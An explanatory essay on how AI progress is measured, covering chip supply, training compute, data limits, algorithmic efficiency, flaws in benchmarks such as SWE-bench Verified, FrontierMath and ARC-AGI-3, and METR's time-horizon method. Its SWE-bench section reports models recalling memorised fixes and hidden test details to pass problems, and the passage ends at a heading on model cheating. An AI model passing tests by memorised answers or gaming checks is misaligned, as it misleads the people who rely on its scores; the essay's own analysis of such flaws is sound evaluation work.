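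Chip supply is growing within the range projected in 2024. That projection had production growing by 30% to 100% a year and new chips becoming 44% faster each year, so the total computing power of new chips would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, it has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, so extrapolating from that year alone would have greatly overestimated later growth. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of chips.

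Supply can meet a projection and still fall short of demand. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens, the output that users pay for, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also reports that demand for AI chips continues to exceed supply. Memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the chips' component costs, which fits a memory shortage, although chips that contain more memory would also raise the share. A shortage complicates the case for either side of the argument, because it limits how fast companies can scale but also shows that customers want more than the companies can deliver.

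In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money or draw on savings to keep building at the same rate. Investment in US computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, and its spending was growing about fourfold a year. An Epoch AI case study of the company concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

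After that, much depends on revenue. According to the 2025 projection, AI developers' revenues had been growing about threefold a year and would justify the investment if that growth continued. Two months of flat revenue at OpenAI are too short a period to refute this, though a flat year would.

Training runs are harder to check than the buildings. The largest run known in spring 2026 produced Grok 4, a model from Musk's AI company, and used about 5×10^26 FLOP. When the model came out in mid-2025, that was more than twice the level implied by fourfold annual growth. The trend had reached that level by spring 2026, and it implies a run of more than 10^27 FLOP by the end of the year. Companies have enough chips for a run of that size, but outsiders may not learn whether anyone has done one.

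### Why GPT-5 used less compute

OpenAI had multiplied training compute by roughly 100 with each numbered generation of GPT. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that it had very likely used less than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI published no figure. This apparent drop in compute seemed to support the headlines that scaling was over.

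Epoch AI offered a different explanation. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times more compute on a model's initial training than on everything afterwards. New reinforcement learning methods then made the later stage so productive that a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the initial training. In Epoch AI's example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on initial training and $2 million afterwards could now cut the initial training to $20 million and still spend $2 million afterwards. Epoch AI warned that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and depends on the benchmark.

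OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, specialised data and time, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. Epoch AI inferred OpenAI's motives, but its account fits the public facts.

Using press reports of OpenAI's finances, Epoch AI estimated that the company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* explains that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and that the final training runs of released models used a small part of the total. Under the definition of scaling used here, OpenAI was still scaling when it trained GPT-5, even though compute for the final training run, the figure most people watch, went down.

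The episode also shows a weakness in the usual trend line, which tracks the largest training runs even though the biggest models often weren't the best. The compute used for those runs was growing about fivefold a year, yet most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, training compute accounted for only about 45% of the variation in scores between models. A correct forecast of the largest training run of 2030 may therefore be a poor guide to the best model of that year.

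Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because it thought low-compute gains from reinforcement learning could not last much more than a year. This forecast is specific enough to be proved wrong. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but checking the forecast requires an estimate of the model's training compute, and no such estimate exists for many closed models.

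### When the text runs out

The best-known forecast about data comes from Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, in *Will we run out of data?* In the 2022 version, they expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In the 2024 revision, they forecast that training datasets would match the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers trained models on more text than is efficient for their size. Companies often do this because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run.

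Epoch AI's later figures fall near the start of that range. In its 2025 projection, the text could run out before 2027, but according to the short version there is enough to last until at least then. Extending the trend in dataset size gives a similar date. Training datasets were growing 2.7-fold a year, and the largest known in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, so at that rate the largest would pass 500 trillion around the beginning of 2028.

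The period covered by the revised forecast has only just begun, so it's too soon to judge the forecast's accuracy. The 2022 date looks too early, given how much usable text the same researchers later found. A clear answer may never be possible, because the leading companies no longer publish the size of their datasets. The AI100 panel's warning about scarce data is consistent with the forecast but isn't a measurement.

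Training compute could keep growing even if the forecast is right about text. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave its R1 model tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, and that the model generated trillions of tokens while practising on them. This kind of training works well when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is much less clear that it works for history, law or good judgement, and a model may have trouble generating anything far from what it has already learned. The text limit is probably real, but its effect may be that checkable skills improve faster than others.

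### Better methods and lower prices

Improvements in algorithmic efficiency let developers reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Over five years, the low end of that range compounds to a reduction of about 20-fold and the high end to about 4,000-fold.

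Hans Gundlach and colleagues disputed what such figures mean in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The earlier estimate implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they tested individual inventions on small models and added others from the literature, they could account for less than 100-fold. They attributed most of the missing gain to the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older design grows with the amount of compute. On this account, the efficiency gain depends on scale, and much of it goes to developers who can already afford large training runs.

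This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether scaling is working. If a company uses four times the compute with methods 2.8 times as efficient, its new model improves as if it had about 11 times the compute. If the company then stops adding compute, its models can still improve at the 2.8-fold rate, and someone who sees only the scores may conclude that scaling continues. People made the opposite mistake with GPT-5, concluding that scaling had failed when better methods had allowed a smaller training run. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, we can't cleanly separate the gains from compute and the gains from better methods, since some of those methods help only at scale.

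*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year. Part of the fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. After adjusting for both, the paper attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms, close to the central estimate for algorithmic progress in training. Epoch AI's estimates of the price decline range from 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. A quoted decline is therefore hard to interpret unless the test and score are given.

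Matching last year's AI abilities has become cheaper, but this year's best results can still be expensive. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more costly models, and the price of running the hardest tests at the frontier has risen. A reasoning model may produce many thousands of tokens on one problem. If each token costs a tenth as much but the model uses 30 times as many, the bill triples. A company that advertises the falling price of a fixed score and a critic who complains about the rising price of a record score can therefore both be right. To compare their claims, readers need the cost of each test run published beside its score.

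## Benchmarks with a fixed set of questions

Companies usually cite a benchmark when they claim that a new model is better than their last one. Many benchmarks saturate within a year or two of their launch, and somebody then writes a harder test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this makes the speed of progress hard to judge, because scores on the two tests aren't comparable and nobody can draw a long trend line through them.

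*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks that major developers cite in their technical reports. Nearly half were saturated, and older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated than newer ones.

### SWE-bench Verified

The first version, SWE-bench, appeared in 2023 and took its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a reported fault that a programmer later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a repair that passes all the tests, which it is not shown.

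Many of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair or badly described. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon quoted their scores on it at almost every model launch. Progress then slowed, with the record rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tried to find out whether the models or the test were responsible. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a detail that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that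 wasn't in the problem description, so a working repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra work that wasn't in the description.

Those percentages amount to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that wrote good repairs but couldn't guess the hidden requirements would therefore score at most about 84%, and the record was already 81%. The flaws also make it hard to interpret the score of nearly 100% that press coverage of the AI Index reported for the same benchmark two months later.

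The audit also found contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, to see what they remembered. The models were a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its chain of thought for one of them, it recalled a setting from the software's release notes. The tests required that setting, but the problem description didn't mention it.

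If memory explains all 31 of those successes, it added 6.2 percentage points to the score, slightly more than the record had gained in six months. OpenAI's audit found contamination in models from three companies but didn't measure how many points it added. The audit also covered only problems that were difficult for o3, so the error rate among the other 362 is unknown. OpenAI has a commercial interest in which tests people take seriously, but its evidence also counts against its own model, and outsiders can inspect the problems, which are public.

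OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. According to OpenAI, the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since begun looking for faulty tasks in that benchmark as well.

### Why percentages mislead about speed

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose six points in six months, while scores on SWE-bench Pro rose 57 points in eight months, although both test similar work. Part of the difference comes from the percentage scale, on which the same improvement in ability moves a score less near 0% or 100% than in the middle.

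A fairer measure is the log-odds of the score, which for a success rate p is

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction inside the brackets is the odds, the number of successes for each failure. A model that scores 2% has odds of 1 to 49, and one that scores 4% has odds of 1 to 24, about twice as high. Going from 50% to 67% also doubles the odds, from 1 to 1 up to about 2 to 1, so both rises add 0.7 to the log-odds. A rise from 10% to 12% is two points, like the rise from 2% to 4%, but it adds only 0.2.

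Suppose a model's ability grows by one log-odds unit every six months, and a model with an ability of zero solves half the test.

| Ability relative to the test | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

Although ability grows at the same rate throughout, the score hardly moves for the first year, and a sceptic could say that models can't do this kind of task. In the middle, the score rises 23 points every half-year, which looks like a breakthrough. Then it levels off, as if progress had stopped.

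Faulty questions make scores level off earlier. If 82 problems in SWE-bench Verified were impossible, the last six months of scores would represent a rise from about 90% to 97% of the fair problems. The odds of solving a fair problem would have risen 3.5-fold, while the published percentages imply a rise of only 1.4-fold. Contamination can make progress look faster than it was, since some of the later successes may have come from memory, so the true rate of improvement can't be recovered from the scores.

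Treating equal steps in log-odds as equal gains in ability assumes that scores follow this particular S-shaped curve. Scores will rise more suddenly on a test whose questions are all about equally hard than on one that mixes easy and hard questions, even for the same models. Researchers who combine many benchmarks into one scale have to make similar assumptions.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished. Tier 4 is the hardest part, and a specialist may need days to solve one of its problems. The model can run code and must submit a definite answer that a program can check. Tier 4 started with 50 problems, 48 of them private. In July 2025 the best model solved three of the 48, or 6.3%, according to *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025). Other accounts put the best score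 at about 5%.

The record then rose to 13% and later 19%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 31% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in spring 2026. Some of this increase may have come from changes to the test. In November 2025 Epoch AI allowed models ten times as many tokens per problem, because models were increasingly running out of tokens, and in January it fixed a faulty grader and a misstated problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists these changes and their dates, more carefully than most benchmarks do.

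Much larger corrections followed. In May 2026 Epoch AI warned in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Once people had checked the results, the figure was 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the new version, released on 12 June, corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores rose for all models, while their ranking stayed similar.

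Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that draws partly on secondary leaderboards, compares GPT-5.5's scores before and after Epoch AI corrected the benchmark. The model scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. If those figures are right, it went from 17 solved problems to about 29, a gain of 12, which is also the number of problems Epoch AI corrected. The corrections could explain the whole gain only if the model solved every corrected problem. Different settings or luck probably helped too, but most of the increase didn't come from a better model, since both scores are for GPT-5.5.

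The errors may also have led researchers to see a limit that wasn't there. Before the audit, Epoch AI counted the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 that any model had solved in any run. These made up 57% of the total, and Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70%. The audit later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, so only 57% had been sound all along. The match may be a coincidence, and models sometimes guessed what a misstated problem was meant to ask. But if the models could together solve nearly every sound problem, their combined score would be expected to level off near 57%.

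On the corrected set, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 in June. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compared this with a score below 10% for Opus 4.5 at the start of the year. If the older score came from the uncorrected set, the correction explains part of the improvement. In September, about 14 months after Tier 4's release, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

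With 41 private problems left, 97.6% means 40 correct answers, and Fable 5's 88% means 36. In log-odds, the gap is about as large as a rise from 6% to 27%, but it comes from four problems. Scores on small tests also vary from one run to the next. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across the two.

FrontierMath also has a conflict of interest, because OpenAI paid for its development and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20, which lets outsiders check for unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the withheld ones. The difference isn't statistically significant, but cheating would produce the opposite result. GPT-5.2 Pro also scored higher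 on the withheld problems.

Who runs the test can matter more than who has seen the questions. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model scored over 32% on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more compute or a different selection of problems. None of that is dishonest, but a buyer comparing OpenAI's figure with an independent score for a rival's model would have been badly misled.

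### ARC-AGI-3

The effect of the harness is clearest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, where the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs, because the designers wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, both published on the same day in September 2026.

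Both runs used the same model and the same games. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The 62.7% run cost about $26,000, and the 99.9% run cost about $19,000.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. In the Standard harness, raising reasoning effort from "none" to "low" cut the score from 35.2% to 17.5%. These results are hard to explain if the score measures only how well the model reasons.

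ARC Prize publishes both because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, so it is better for comparing models over time. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer would use. TNW describes how news outlets, including TNW itself, mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. That is still a very large improvement, but if we treat the scores as plain percentages, the mismatched comparison makes the gain in log-odds look about three times as large.

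OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the model's reasoning and compressing its conversation tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. Strands Agents, which makes software for running models, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands' own harness, against an official score of 30.16%. The company was testing its own product, so the claim needs an outside check. If it holds up, a score near 100% no longer distinguishes Astra from Opus 5, which scored half as much as Astra under equal conditions.

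ARC Prize also had about 500 members of the public, not chosen for any skill at puzzles, play the games before the launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This is a harder standard than the average person's performance, because people who failed a level don't count towards its baseline. Astra, run in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong.

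### Whether a test measures the skill in its name

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, while the real world often has neither. Any benchmark raises the same doubt about construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A high score on a "reasoning" test may come from reasoning or from familiarity with that kind of question.

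*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) is a systematic review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences on AI and language processing. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The other 84% gave readers no help in judging whether one model's lead over another was more than chance. The review shows that weak methods are the norm even in peer-reviewed work, though it covers only published academic benchmarks and doesn't quantify how far each one fails to measure what it is meant to.

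Second Thoughts gives an early example of a benchmark that didn't measure what it was meant to. By 2018, language models scored higher than people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. The paper also argues that benchmarks almost always measure what is easy to measure. Their tasks are self-contained and have a clear rule for success, while much paid work depends on unwritten context and on dealing with other people. Rising scores are therefore good evidence that models are improving at self-contained tasks, but much weaker evidence that they are improving at jobs.

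Selecting questions because models fail them can also distort a benchmark's scores. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions from specialists in more than a hundred subjects, and includes only questions that leading models of the time had failed. No leading model scored above 10% at the launch, partly because of this selection. The filter can also keep questions whose official answers are wrong, because models that answer them correctly are marked as failing. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research.

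### What a better benchmark needs

A benchmark needs hidden questions to help settle arguments about scaling, because models can memorise the answers to public ones. But Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with private questions saturated as readily as public ones, which makes sense because models can still improve without having seen the questions. They also found that tests written by experts took longer to saturate than those written by crowds of online workers. Hiding the questions also makes mistakes harder to find. Anyone could look up the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, whereas the errors in FrontierMath remained until Epoch AI audited its own benchmark.

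The questions have to be hard enough for scores to keep rising for several years. To allow for this, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had proved or disproved as of August 2026. The model must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the test needs no answer key. Every model works without human help and has a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). But models can improve a lot while their scores stay near zero or near 100%, and nobody knows how many of the conjectures any person or model could resolve.

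An independent group should run the test, using one harness and publishing the cost of each run. ARC Prize already does this, and its results for Astra show why a single score is not enough. Human baselines need the same care, because "human level" depends on which humans took the test. Digital Applied reports that about 40 strong students and experts at an MIT competition averaged 19% on 23 easier FrontierMath problems. Together they solved 35%, so either figure could serve as the human score.

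Error bars show how much of a difference in scores could be luck. For a model that solves about half the questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly 14 points either way on a test of 48 questions, 4 points on 500, and 2 points on 2,500. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, which is a lot of work when each one takes a mathematician weeks to write.

| Benchmark | What it offers | What it gives up |
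|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Mostly private problems, independent runs, published token limits | Few problems, access for OpenAI, almost no room left at the top |
| FrontierMath Erdős | No answers to leak, machine-checked proofs, equal budgets | A human baseline, and any detail among models that solve nothing |
| ARC-AGI-3 | About 500 human players, published costs, labelled harnesses | Breadth, since every task is a small game |
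| SWE-bench Pro | Hundreds of tasks from real software | Secrecy for the public tasks, and certainty that the tests are fair |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Many questions across many subjects | Reliable answers in some subjects, and any link to practical work |

ARC Prize's annual contest for the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, meets the requirements for hidden questions and stated cost especially well. ARC Prize reports that the winning entry in 2025 scored 24% on a private test set at $0.20 per task. But a contest for such cheap systems provides little evidence about what the largest models can do.

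The remaining requirement is that some models take both the old test and its replacement, so that researchers can work out how the two sets of scores correspond and continue the trend line. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Only six models in his sample had scores on both. With scores in log-odds, the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.98, so a given gain on the old test went with almost the same gain on the new one. With scores in percentages, the slope was 1.31.

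That result gives some support to using log-odds, but six models are too few to rely on. The true slope could plausibly lie between 0.79 and 1.16, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from equal gains would take about 23 shared models. He recommends choosing them in advance, from several developers and across the whole range of old scores. To follow this advice, a benchmark's makers would have to run all of these models, including older and weaker ones, on both tests before retiring the old test.

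## Time horizons and capability indexes

Individual benchmarks saturate too soon to show a trend over many years, so two organisations have each built a measure meant to put models released years apart on a single scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

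### How METR arrives at a number of hours

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on each task. They get mostly the same instructions and tools as the model and are asked to finish as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it generally uses an expert's estimate.

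The model then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or fail. A long task has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault, can count as a task of many hours.

Next METR fits a curve to the model's results. As METR (2026) explains, the estimated chance of success on a task of length t is

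p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half when x is zero. That happens when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that twenty versions of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

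The same formula, turned round, gives the task length for any success rate:

t = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

On METR's first set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Both come from the same curve, on which the horizon at success rate p is the 50% horizon times ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β). At 80%, this gives 27 = 289·(1/4)^(1/β), so β is about 0.58, and each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by about a third. The same formula gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds.

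The seven-second figure is too uncertain to take literally because it depends on the far end of the curve, where a few failures on very short tasks can change the result enormously. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken ones could ruin the estimate.

People often misread the 50% figure too. The time horizon measures task length by how long people take, and models usually finish much faster. The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, so the success rate on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

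### The trend and its revisions

In January 2026 METR replaced the first suite of 170 tasks, TH1, with a suite of 228, TH1.1. It estimated time horizons for some models on both suites. The table gives these models' 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
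| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR plots each leading model's time horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date. A straight line on that chart means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

| Period | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Yearly growth implied by TH1.1 |
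|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using TH1 for models before 2023 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The often-quoted doubling times of seven months and four months are both METR figures, for different periods. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. In the table, recent growth ranges from sevenfold to seventeenfold a year depending on the starting year, and METR gave no confidence interval for the shortest period, which has the fewest models. The commentary also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of companies' compute. Ord expects a slowdown for much the same reason.

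Part of the apparent speed-up between the two suites came from the choice of tasks. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of a later version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Raising the estimates for new models and lowering them for old ones makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It also changed its harness, but three models had nearly the same horizons on the new tasks with either harness.

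METR made another correction in March. Its software had mistakenly penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too flat. Strong models succeed at most tasks in the suite, so a curve that is too flat falls to 50% at too long a task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% cut equals only about six weeks of progress.

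Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours after the correction. By May, models were nearly too capable for the suite to measure. That month METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Unrealistic tasks and unusual testers

The writer Nathan Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human testers are a small, unrepresentative group. METR largely concedes the first point. Its tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks. Models also do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. METR (2026) adds that no task involves repeated exchanges with a person. Nobody can therefore say whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year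 project alone or would need a manager's usual feedback.

METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons. These results support the trend, but they don't make a horizon in hours a good guide to how much work a company can hand over to AI. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents at the company completed only 46% of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours.

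The testers have about five years' relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. But they lack the background knowledge of someone who does the work every day, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. It thinks an expert who already knows the project would probably finish faster than its task lengths suggest.

If every task length is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in task lengths affect the trend, allowing for failed human attempts, tasks that only one or two people had tried, and lengths that METR had estimated. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much more sensitive. A systematic error as large as the typical difference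 between testers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%.

ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger testers. If it had, long tasks would look shorter than they are for an average tester, and METR would have underestimated recent models' horizons relative to those of older models. The true doubling time would then be shorter than METR's estimate, whereas critics of the testers usually expect their objection to make it longer.

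Another doubt is whether the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty for a model at all. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Tasks hardly got harder for the models between two minutes and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

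Models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of one hour, so some of the rapid growth in that period was easier than it looks on the chart. The same finding makes the later growth from one hour to 12 more impressive, because longer tasks in that range really are harder. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did, and he recommends publishing diagnostic plots beside every horizon.

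### Success half the time

Gary Marcus objects to measuring time horizons at a 50% success rate, since few people would accept an employee or a tool that fails at half its tasks. METR also publishes 80% horizons and reports that they follow a very similar trend. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. If 80% horizons double every 131 days, they would reach Opus 4.5's 50% horizon about 15 months later. Marcus is right that headlines quoting only the 50% figure exaggerate what users can rely on, but his objection doesn't show that reliability has stopped improving.

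A 50% success rate is more useful when the model's work is easy to check. A programmer whose tests quickly catch a bad fix can let the model try again, while someone who relies on a model's legal advice may not notice a mistake until much later.

The 80% figure is also probably too low because of the shape of the curve. METR demonstrated this with Opus 4.6 by changing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's results, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. A few failures on easy tasks had stretched the original curve, and without them it could drop more steeply. With the other reasonable curves that METR tried, 50% horizons for recent models fell by up to 35% and 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

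### Too few long tasks

TH1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first suite. None takes longer than 30 hours. METR had times from people who completed the task for only five of the 31, and estimated the rest. The time-horizon estimates for the strongest models therefore depend on a few long tasks, most of whose lengths are estimated rather than measured.

METR found that 80% of individual human times lay within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates within a factor of four. When measurements are this noisy, the tasks that appear longest tend to be ones whose length was overestimated. A rough correction for this would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR considers the size of the effect very uncertain. Excluding the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, would lower the horizon from 12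 hours to just over seven. Most of that drop comes from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them.

METR answers that these alternatives mostly fall inside its published intervals, which are very wide. The interval for Opus 4.5 on TH1.1 runs from under three hours to over 12 hours, a little more than two doublings, or about nine months of progress at the rate since 2023. An error of this size makes it hard to rank two models released within a few months of each other, but it matters much less for the long-term trend, because horizons have grown almost a hundredfold since GPT-4.

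### When a model cheats

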